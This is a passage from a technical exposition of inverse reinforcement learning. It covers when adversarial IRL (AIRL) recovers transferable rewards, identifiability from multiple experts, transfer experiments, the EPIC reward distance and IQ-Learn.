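Even with a state-only g, a good fit does not always determine g and h. In the two-room example, adding 2 to both g and h at the start leaves f unchanged for every transition, because nothing leads back to the start. The discriminator's output is therefore unchanged too, but the learned reward now gives the agent 2 for standing at the start. This does no harm while the agent has to leave. In a new building where it may wait at the start, it would mostly stand still instead of going to X.

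Fu and colleagues exclude such cases with a decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

Rooms X and Y are linked because both follow from the start, but the start is not linked to either. If the agent could also stay where it is, the start would follow from itself, as X and Y do, and all three would be linked. Fu and colleagues note that adding such self-transitions is enough in any environment where the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, and that all their test environments satisfy the condition.

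To see what the links achieve, suppose that a(s) + b(s′) = c(s) + d(s′) for every possible transition. Rearranging gives

a(s) − c(s) = d(s′) − b(s′).

The left side does not depend on which successor the agent reaches, so d − b must have the same value at all successors of s. Linked states therefore have the same value of d − b, and if all states are linked, both d − b and a − c are constant.

The exact recovery result follows in one step. With deterministic dynamics and a perfectly trained discriminator,

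g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

If we group the terms that depend on s and those that depend on s′, the argument above gives h = V + C and g = r + (1 − γ)C for some constant C, so AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer add the condition that γ is positive, because with γ = 0 the equation no longer depends on the next state.

### Two theorems about disentangled rewards

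Fu and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on adversarial training. Suppose the true reward r is state-only, the dynamics are decomposable, and some method finds a state-only reward r′ with the same soft-optimal policy as r. Then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by some function k of the state, so that Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − k(s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

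r′(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s′) | s, a] − k(s).

Everything except the expectation depends only on s, so the expectation must be the same for every action. If each action leads to exactly one next state, all successors of s have the same k, and decomposability makes k constant across states. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which does not affect the optimal policy unless the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

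The other theorem is a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Fu and colleagues prove it with an example. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is +1 at A and −1 at B. If the agent is instead rewarded at S, with +1 for action a and −1 for action b, the best behaviour is the same. But if the dynamics change so that action a leads to B, an agent following the action rewards still picks a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

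A more general argument applies to any action-dependent reward. In an environment where all actions in a state have the same effect, they are all equally good under a state-only reward, but an action-dependent reward can make some better than others. The two rewards then have different optimal policies.

However, the theorem as stated also rules out rewards that depend on the next state, which is too strong. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, provided s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. In the two-room example, the full f still favors the door to X after the builder swaps the doors. It gives −1.24 to the left door, which now leads to Y, and −0.34 to the right door, so a policy trained on it reaches X with probability 0.71. Shaping prevents transfer only when it has to be represented as a function of state and action alone, because the action's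 reward then depends on where the action led under the old dynamics.

### What exact recovery assumes

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the exact result. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic and decomposable, and training must reach the exact optimum. The derivation also needs a soft-optimal expert, because otherwise log π_E is not the advantage for the true reward.

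Rawat and Rust think economic data rarely meet these assumptions, since what people gain or pay usually depends on their actions. Road networks fit the assumptions better. Zhao and Liang applied AIRL to taxi journeys in Shanghai in a 2023 study, and Rawat and Rust attribute its success partly to the deterministic outcome of each turn on a road network. However, that study aimed to reproduce routes, which is an easier test than transfer.

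Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that conditions which guarantee transfer when the learner knows the expert's whole policy may not guarantee it when the learner has only a limited set of demonstrations.

### When outcomes are random

Fu and colleagues suggest that in a random environment f(s, a, s′) can be viewed as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The advantage leaves out information about the reward. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and an even gamble on +1 or −1, the soft-optimal expert gambled half the time whatever the stakes, so its behaviour contains no information about how much it could win or lose.

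Yet the states for winning, losing and playing safe are all linked, since each can follow from the start. The proof of the disentanglement theorem fails where it infers that successor states have equal values because their expected values are equal. Here the values +1 and −1 average to 0, the value of the safe state, although the three values differ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the stronger requirement of completeness, which holds when the dynamics are varied enough that only a constant function has the same average after every action.

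AIRL can even converge to a definite wrong answer. At the optimum, D is ½ on every transition, so f must equal log ½ both when the gamble wins and when it loses. The two cases differ only in h(s′), so h must be the same for winning and losing. Each of these states has a single action that ends the episode, so f is log 1 = 0 in both, and g must also be the same in both. The learned reward reproduces the expert's choices perfectly but makes losing as good as winning. In a new environment where the agent could pick the outcome directly, it would choose to lose as often as to win.

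### Three transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered it up to a constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward learned a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward, but the policy trained on the state-action reward was only slightly better than choosing actions at random. If the transitions had random outcomes, as the description suggests, the test went beyond the conditions of the exact recovery theorem.

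In the second test, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal. The opening in the wall was on the left during training, and the researchers then moved it to the right. The point reached the goal consistently only when AIRL used a state-only reward. The state-action rewards and the policy copied from GAIL sent the point along its old path, which was now blocked.

The third test changed the agent. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards from demonstrations, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

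| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL, policy transferred without retraining | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With the learned reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. No demonstration contained this gait, because the intact ant's best policy was to run sideways.

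The comparison with GAIL is less even than it looks from the scores, because AIRL trained a new policy on the damaged body, while GAIL's policy had no practice with it. AIRL with a state-action reward is a fairer comparison because it also retrained. Fu and colleagues report that none of the alternatives moved forward.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes behaviour under the state-only rewards as optimal or near-optimal. That fits the 16-state problems, but the ant reached only 41% of the score possible with the true reward. The learned reward may explain part of the gap, since the experts were ordinary reinforcement learning policies whose choices need not follow the soft-optimal model.

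The experiments also provide little evidence about transferring a complicated reward. On the continuous tasks, g was a linear function and only h was a neural network. A linear g can absorb less shaping than a network could, which probably helped the transfer, but a deep reward network might not have the same protection.

### Later tests of transfer

*oIRL* (2020), by Venuto, Precup and colleagues, compared AIRL with a version that divides a task into sub-tasks, each with its own reward and policy. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, the version with four sub-tasks scored 167.1, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 335.4. On an ant with legs twice as long, the scores were −11.6, −1.7 and 142.9, respectively.

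Venuto and colleagues moved the trained policy itself to the changed ant and did not train a new one on the learned reward. Their figures therefore measure how well the old policy works on a changed body and don't replicate Fu and colleagues' result, although the shortened-leg score is close to the 130.3 reported there. The figures also show that an ant with one short leg can get 40% of the achievable score without any retraining. A similar score in another test is therefore weak evidence of a good reward unless the copied policy does badly in that test, as it did in Fu and colleagues' test.

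*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer repetition, in response to several papers that had found poor transfer after replacing AIRL's original policy learner with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards entropy. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this replacement caused the poor transfer. They tried SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, both for learning the reward and for training the new policy.

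They repeated the moved-wall and disabled-ant tests and added two harder maze transfers and an ant with doubled legs. Across five runs of each, learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best, and came close to training on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC led to poor transfer whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The good results held for six saved versions of the reward from late in training, so they did not depend on stopping at one particular point.

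This supports Fu and colleagues' claim that AIRL can learn transferable rewards, and shows that the choice of policy learner affects the results. Replacing SAC with PPO in the new environment reduced performance in most of the tests, so a weak score there may also come from a failure to optimise a good reward.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They prove that SAC leaves an extra term in the learned reward, γαE[log π(a′ | s′)], which depends on the old dynamics (α is the weight on entropy). But they assume that the expert maximises ordinary reward while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. In Fu and colleagues' theorem, both maximise reward plus entropy, and the term disappears.

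The follow-up by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a different reason. Reusing experience from older policies requires importance weights, which make the updates noisier. But standard SAC does not use these weights, so the argument does not clearly apply to the algorithm they tested. PPO may learn better rewards, but the cause is still unclear.

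### A simpler condition that proves too little

Both papers also try to replace decomposability, which they describe as restrictive and hard to check. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's choice of actions. Both papers claim that for γ close to 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

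Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition. All but one of the singular values of P − I lie close to 1, and the remaining one is 0. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this, although wide barriers in a maze moved the values further from 1. They conclude that poor transfer must come from the training algorithm rather than from AIRL itself.

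The rank condition cannot support that conclusion. In an environment with two states and two actions, where either action moves the agent to each state with probability ½, the matrix P − I has entries of −½ and ½ and rank 1, as required. But the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, so the expert picks both actions equally often under any state-only reward. A learner could assign a reward of 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, or the reverse, and fit the behaviour equally well. These two rewards would lead to opposite policies in an environment where the actions did affect the next state.

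The mistake is to average over actions. Fu and colleagues' proof relies on every action in a state giving the same expected k, and averaging replaces all these equations with one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also offer a three-state counterexample to decomposability. The agent never leaves the first or third state, and from the second it moves to each of the three with probability ⅓. All three states are linked, but the rank is only 1. If the second state has a single action with a random outcome, the counterexample is valid and decomposability is not enough, much as in the gamble. If it instead has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert uses them equally, P is the same. But each action then gives its own equation, so k must be equal in all three states and Fu and colleagues' theorem holds.

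### Rewards that depend on the action

In many tasks, the reward should depend on the agent's actions, for example because they use energy or money, and a state-only reward cannot express this directly. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Qureshi, Boots and Yip, keeps an action-dependent reward and instead restricts the potential, which measures empowerment, roughly how much influence the agent's actions have over the next state. A second network helps estimate empowerment by guessing the action from the states before and after it.

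Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe its experiments as showing transfer to environments with a different structure or different dynamics. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorem about state-only rewards, which concerns rewards that work under all possible dynamics. An action-dependent reward can still work for the few changes tested in an experiment. But tying the potential h to empowerment does not guarantee that h equals the expert's value function, as it must for g to equal the true reward.

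Knowing the reward of one action in every state is a firmer basis. Rawat and Rust describe work from 2026 in which Lee and colleagues used AIRL to study readers of serialised fiction. After each episode, a reader either continues or stops for good. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping to 0, as well as the potential of the state that it leads to. For that action, the decomposition reduces to

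f(s, stop) = −h(s).

At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the action's probability, so the potential h(s) is −log π(stop | s), which we can estimate from how often readers stop in state s.

Suppose that 20% of readers stop after the current episode and 50% of the rest stop after the next one. The potentials for these two episodes are 1.61 and 0.69. The probability of continuing after the current episode is 0.8, and its logarithm is −0.22, so with γ = 0.9 the reward for continuing is −0.22 − 0.9 × 0.69 + 1.61 = 0.76. Fixing the potential separates the immediate reward for reading from the value of the episodes still to come.

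Lee and colleagues used the text of the chapters as the state and predicted the effect of different prices. Their estimates suggest that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones. These predictions depend on the reward for stopping, which cannot be checked against the data. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong value for this reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions.

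## When the true reward can be identified

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which rewards could have produced a soft-optimal expert's policy, assuming we know how often the expert takes each action in each state. There are always infinitely many such rewards, but watching the same expert in a second environment can eliminate most of them.

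### Every reward that fits

A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the states that can follow action a. The policy fixes the first term but places no restriction on V. To see this, pick any function V of the state and use the formula to define a reward. Then r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + V(s). If we exponentiate this and sum over the actions, we get e^V(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations for the new reward. Those equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the value function and π is the soft-optimal policy.

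A problem with 16 states and four actions has 64 rewards. The policy gives 48 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the other 16 are free, one value V for each state. Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the advantage, which the simplest form of AIRL learns. If the expert is soft-optimal and the researcher knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight on entropy, any two solutions differ only by an expected shaping term.

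*Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, by Skalse and colleagues, compares data sources by the ambiguity each leaves in the reward. A record of strictly optimal actions gives only inequalities, so it rules out fewer rewards than a soft-optimal policy does. A learner that knew the expert's soft Q-values could compute V from them, which would remove the freedom to add shaping. It would still know only the average reward of each action, not how the reward varies with the outcome.

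### Two buildings are better than one

In the two-room example, let L and R be the rewards for going through the left and right doors, and X and Y the rewards for being in the two rooms. In the original building, the expert takes the left door with probability 0.71. The log-odds of this choice are 0.9, so any reward that fits must satisfy

(L − R) + 0.9(X − Y) = 0.9.

Very different rewards do.

| L − R | X − Y | Reaches X, original doors | Reaches X, swapped doors |
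|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1.8 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

After the builder swaps the doors, the expert takes the right door with probability 0.71, which gives

(L − R) − 0.9(X − Y) = −0.9.

Adding the two equations gives L = R, and subtracting them gives X − Y = 1. So the expert doesn't care which door it uses, and its reward for X is 1 higher than for Y. We couldn't infer either fact from one building alone.

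Some ambiguity remains because, in both buildings, the agent passes through the start once and then enters one room. Adding the same amount to the rewards for both doors, or for both rooms, therefore doesn't change its behavior. Those amounts would matter in a building where the agent could wait at the start.

A second discount factor can replace the second building. Suppose another expert has the same reward but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. In the original building its log-odds are 0.5, so (L − R) + 0.5(X − Y) = 0.5. Subtracting this from the first expert's equation leaves 0.4(X − Y) = 0.4, so X − Y = 1 and L = R, as before.

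This works only if the researcher knows both discount factors. If the researcher mistakenly uses 0.7 for the second expert, the equations give X − Y = 2 and L − R = −0.9. The resulting reward is wrong, even though it reproduces both experts perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy domain with two experts. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, some reward reproduced both policies, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

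### A test for several experts

In general, each expert gives one formula for the reward, with its own unknown value function. Setting two experts' formulas equal gives a linear equation for every state-action pair:

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s).

With two experts and |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward never changes an expert's behaviour when the process goes on forever. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. For three experts, the corresponding matrix needs rank 3|S| − 1. According to Kang and colleagues, the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already published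 a related condition in 2002, which Cao and colleagues later rediscovered.

Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed the test. On a grid of 100 cells, they recovered the reward both from two experts who faced different amounts of random movement and from two experts with different discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of what the agent does. For example, a commuter may love sunny days, but the weather will be the same on any route, so this preference never affects the choice of route.

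The ambiguity may be harmless, since a preference that never affects choices in the old environments may not affect them in the new one either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second, weaker test of whether observing an expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward further. If it would not, every reward that fits the old experts also gives an optimal policy in the new environment. On a windy grid with 400 states, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under other wind patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

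A model of a company's investment decisions gave a similar result. The matrix had rank 552, below the required 799, because the company cannot control shocks to its productivity. The reward still passed the weaker test for a company facing much larger shocks. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover it exactly.

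### When one expert is enough

A single expert can also be enough to identify the reward if the researcher knows something about its form. In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied tasks that last a fixed number of steps and have the same reward function at every step. On the last step, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward, while earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Observing how the policy changes as the end approaches therefore gives some of the information that a second environment would.

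Whether the true reward can be identified depends on which states can follow which. Suppose a person can only alternate between two towns, choosing among several roads each time. Adding 1 to every reward in one town and subtracting 1/γ from every reward in the other doesn't affect the person's choice of road. Cao and colleagues, who extend Kim and colleagues' result to random outcomes, show that this kind of rigid cycle always prevents the reward from being identified.

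With deterministic transitions, the reward can be identified up to a constant if the task is long enough and the agent can reach every state from the start and return to the start by two loops whose lengths have no common factor. The researcher must also know the policy at each step and any reward given at the end. For example, if the start state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, then A has loops of lengths 2 and 3, and seven steps are enough.

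Another restriction, used by AIRL, is to make the reward depend only on the state. The gamble showed that decomposability alone is not enough when outcomes are random. Cao and colleagues prove that it is enough if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The gamble doesn't meet this condition because it has only two actions for three possible outcomes.

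The data can also rule out a state-only reward. If two doors lead to the same room and a soft-optimal expert prefers one of them, no state-only reward fits the expert's behavior.

### Almost fitting both experts

All these results assume that the researcher knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of how badly a reward that fits only approximately can fail. It has two states and two actions, with a true reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the action has no effect on what happens next. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The experts in both environments therefore act almost at random.

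Any nonzero effect, however tiny, satisfies the rank test. Yet when the effect is tiny, the true reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. If the agent could instead choose whether to stay in the rewarded state, the soft Bellman equations with γ = 0.9 show that the expert would leave it 34% of the time, while a policy trained on the reversed reward would leave 64% of the time.

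Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a space of reward changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal, and the angle θ measures how differently two such spaces are oriented, ignoring the constants that they always share. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

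where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large.

The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. Its constant includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on entropy. If R and τ are both 1 and γ is 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these are large, worst-case constants. For a single expert, they prove the more modest guarantee that the learned reward transfers to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original.

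They tested the theory on a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different. As the theory predicts, this brought the learned reward closer to the true one and made it transfer better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions permuted.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

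When demonstrations are hard to collect, the researcher should choose the environments carefully. After enough demonstrations in the original two-room building, another one there adds little, while one in the swapped building starts to separate the reward for the doors from the reward for the rooms. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

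One method assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the expert is soft-optimal with a known weight on entropy, and that the learner can pick from a finite set of environments. For each environment, the learner calculates how much the expert's behaviour would change if each reward weight changed slightly. It then requests a demonstration in the environment that would provide the most information about the least certain weights. This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first requests demonstrations in all the environments in turn.

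After this warm-up, the upper bound on the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may also have a loss that no amount of data removes, if the task there depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

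In one test, the learner had ten random environments with 20 states and five actions each. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, averaged over 20 runs. The table shows these losses multiplied by 100. "Even" means that all pairs of training environments differed by similar amounts, and "uneven" means that some pairs were much more alike than others.

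| Method | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

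With one training environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. The main argument for learning a reward is that it can be reused in new environments, but here that held only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing where to collect demonstrations helped most when some environments were nearly identical, because cycling through them all wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The version without a warm-up did best, although the proof requires one.

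The advantage was larger in a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no cell it can reach is better than another.

All these environments are small enough to solve exactly, and the simulated experts follow the soft-optimal model perfectly. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems and neural-network rewards to future work.

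### Learning the reward and the new policy together

The usual way to transfer a reward is to learn it in the old environment, freeze it and then train a policy in the new one. Any error in the frozen reward carries over into the new policy's values. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve for the reward and the new policy jointly, using recorded transitions from both environments.

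They first have to decide which reward to estimate. Like Lee and colleagues in the study of fiction readers, they do this by assuming a value in each state for either the reward of one action or the average reward under some reference policy. This assumption makes the reward unique, and the method then improves the estimate of that reward.

Each environment has its own Bellman equation, and with finite data the learner solves the first one only approximately. In the two-stage method, a small error left in the first equation causes a proportional error in the new environment's values. The joint method in effect calculates how the leftover error would distort the reward and corrects the second equation for it, which cancels the proportional part of the error in the new values. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

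The guarantee assumes that the recorded data cover the situations the new policy will encounter and that the learner's function classes contain the true solutions. The bound on the policy's loss is then inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, which differed in its dynamics, discount factor and weight on entropy. Joint learning reduced the average squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss compared with the optimal policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, less than 2%. With two higher weights on entropy, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%. Joint learning is clearly better for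 estimating how well patients would do under a policy, but in this test it hardly improved the policy itself.

### Experts who don't fit the model

Everything so far depends on knowing how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, and show that many such pairs produce the same policy.

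The expert's behaviour in the two-room example could have any of three explanations. The expert may be soft-optimal and value X 1 more than Y. It may value X 1 less than Y and be soft-pessimal, choosing worse actions with exponentially higher probability. Or it may have no preferences and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Observing the expert in a second building would not identify the reward, because the soft-optimal and soft-pessimal experts behave identically in every building.

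Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens a description, and an expert with no preferences needs no description of a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher must make assumptions about what people want or how they err, which cannot be learned from observation.

Skalse and Abate found that even very mild departures from the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One cause is that the formula at the start of this section contains the logarithm of each action's probability. If an expert takes an action once in 10,000 times instead of once in 1,000, the behaviour hardly changes, but log π(a | s) falls by 2.3. A mistaken discount factor can also cause errors, as in the earlier example where it produced a false preference between two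 doors. A mistaken weight on entropy is less serious, since it multiplies the whole reward by a positive number and leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged.

The usual reply is that a modest assumption, that people tend to choose what they prefer, is enough to rule out the soft-pessimal expert. If the expert is also close to soft-optimal, the transfer guarantees still hold in a weaker form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a term for the expert's suboptimality to their bounds, and in Villin and colleagues' version the additional error is proportional to that suboptimality. Rolland and colleagues' results also hold if another strongly convex function replaces the expert's entropy bonus, though they leave open whether this describes people any better.

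I find this reply convincing for small, unsystematic mistakes. It is less convincing for the commuter who has never discovered the free route and so makes the same large mistake every morning. We also can't confirm from the demonstrations alone that the expert's suboptimality is small, because its size is defined by the true reward.

### Comparing two rewards directly

In an experiment where the researcher knows the true reward, they can judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy under the true reward. A poor score may come from the training algorithm, as the comparison of SAC and PPO suggested, and a good score applies only to the environment tested. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different.

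Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the distance between the two rewards after applying the shaping term that brings them closest together. This distance depends on the environment's dynamics. In 2020, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed the EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) distance, which does not depend on the dynamics and is computed in two steps.

The first step replaces each reward R with a standard version that is the same for all shaped forms of R:

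C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, every term containing Φ cancels.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over randomly drawn transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive scale factor, and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

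For a state-only reward, the standard version is γ times the difference between the reward of the next state and the average reward. In the two-room example, the true rewards for the start, X and Y are 0, 1 and 0. AIRL could also have learned 2, 1 and 0, which fits the original building equally well. If all three states are equally likely in the random draws, the correlation between these two rewards is 0, so their distance is 0.71. Training a policy on each reward in the original building would not reveal this difference.

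Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even under different dynamics. A large distance is harder to interpret because the random draws include transitions that may be impossible in every environment the researcher cares about. The distance also depends on the chosen distributions. If the start made up only 2% of draws and X and Y 49% each, the correlation between the same two rewards would rise to 0.86 and the distance would fall to 0.27.

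## Occupancy matching without a discriminator

GAIL and AIRL train two networks against each other, and the balance between them is easily upset. Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to imitate well on four simulated robots despite extensive tuning, and Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Both groups paired AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), the policy learner that Zhang and colleagues later linked to poor transfer, so AIRL itself may not be at fault. Still, a method is hard to rely on if it stops working when one standard component is swapped for another. Adversarial training also takes a lot of interaction with the environment, and GAIL's reward is usually flat by the end of training.

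Successor feature matching avoids the adversarial game by computing its reward weights with a subtraction. IQ-Learn avoids it by learning a Q-function that determines both the policy and a reward.

### From rewards to Q-functions

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from Ho and Ermon's objective, in which an opponent picks the reward and the learner picks the policy:

max over r of min over π of [Σ ρ_E r − Σ ρ_π r − H(π) − ψ(r)].

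They then use the soft Bellman equation backwards. For a given policy, let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over the policy's actions. Any Q-function then implies a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

When γ is below 1, each reward also comes from exactly one Q-function, so the opponent can choose Q instead of r and still produce any reward.

After this substitution, the learner's expected reward plus entropy is the expected discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) along its trajectories. The terms cancel as potentials do in reward shaping, leaving only E[V(s₀)], the expected value of the starting state, so the learner's occupancy measure no longer appears in the objective.

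The inner minimisation disappears too, because the best policy for a given Q is the soft-optimal one, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). This leaves a single function to maximise:

J(Q) = Σ ρ_E (Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]) − E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r).

The penalty ψ again determines how the method measures the mismatch in visits. Limiting the size of the reward gives the total variation distance, limiting how fast it can change gives the Wasserstein distance, and penalizing its square gives the χ² divergence. Garg and colleagues mostly use the squared penalty. They prove that a single Q-function maximizes J, and that J is concave as long as no reward is so large that raising it further would add more penalty than reward. These results apply to a table of Q-values, and as with neural-network rewards, the concavity does not carry over to a network's weights.

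With continuous actions, the sum inside V is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network with SAC. This brings back a second network, but each policy step moves towards exp(Q − V), so it never moves the policy away from the solution.

ValueDICE (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2020) had already learned a Q-function from stored transitions or from demonstrations alone. It minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. Garg and colleagues point out that its objective contains the logarithm of an average over the expert's data, and that estimating this average from small batches biases the gradient. They add that the policy is still trained adversarially against the Q-function, and that its updates can lead away from the soft-optimal policy. In their test on the half-cheetah with one demonstration, ValueDICE began to overfit after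 about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn stayed near the expert's score.

### Cloning with a penalty

The cancellation that removed the learner's visits works for the expert's visits as well. Averaged over ρ_E, V(s) − γV(s′) also adds up to E[V(s₀)]. With a squared penalty of strength c, the objective therefore becomes

J(Q) = Σ ρ_E log π(a | s) − c Σ ρ_E r(s, a)².

The first term is the behavioural cloning objective. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn would reduce to cloning, and infinitely many Q-functions would fit equally well. The dynamics enter only through the value of the next state, which is part of the implied reward r(s, a). When Garg and colleagues removed that value by setting γ to zero, training on a pole-balancing task became unstable and returns fell sharply.

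The offline version of IQ-Learn optimises this expression using only the demonstrations. The online version estimates E[V(s₀)] from stored transitions, half from the expert and half from the learner. On the simulated robots, Garg and colleagues also apply the penalty to the learner's own transitions. This pulls Q(s, a) towards γV(s′), so an action that leads back to valuable states gains value even if the expert never demonstrated it.

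Using the dynamics helps in a 100-step task with one demonstration. In the demonstration, the expert's first action happens to lead straight to a good state, but half the time the same action leads to another state from which the agent has to recover. The cloned policy had no training data for that state and scored 54 out of 100, while online IQ-Learn scored 100.

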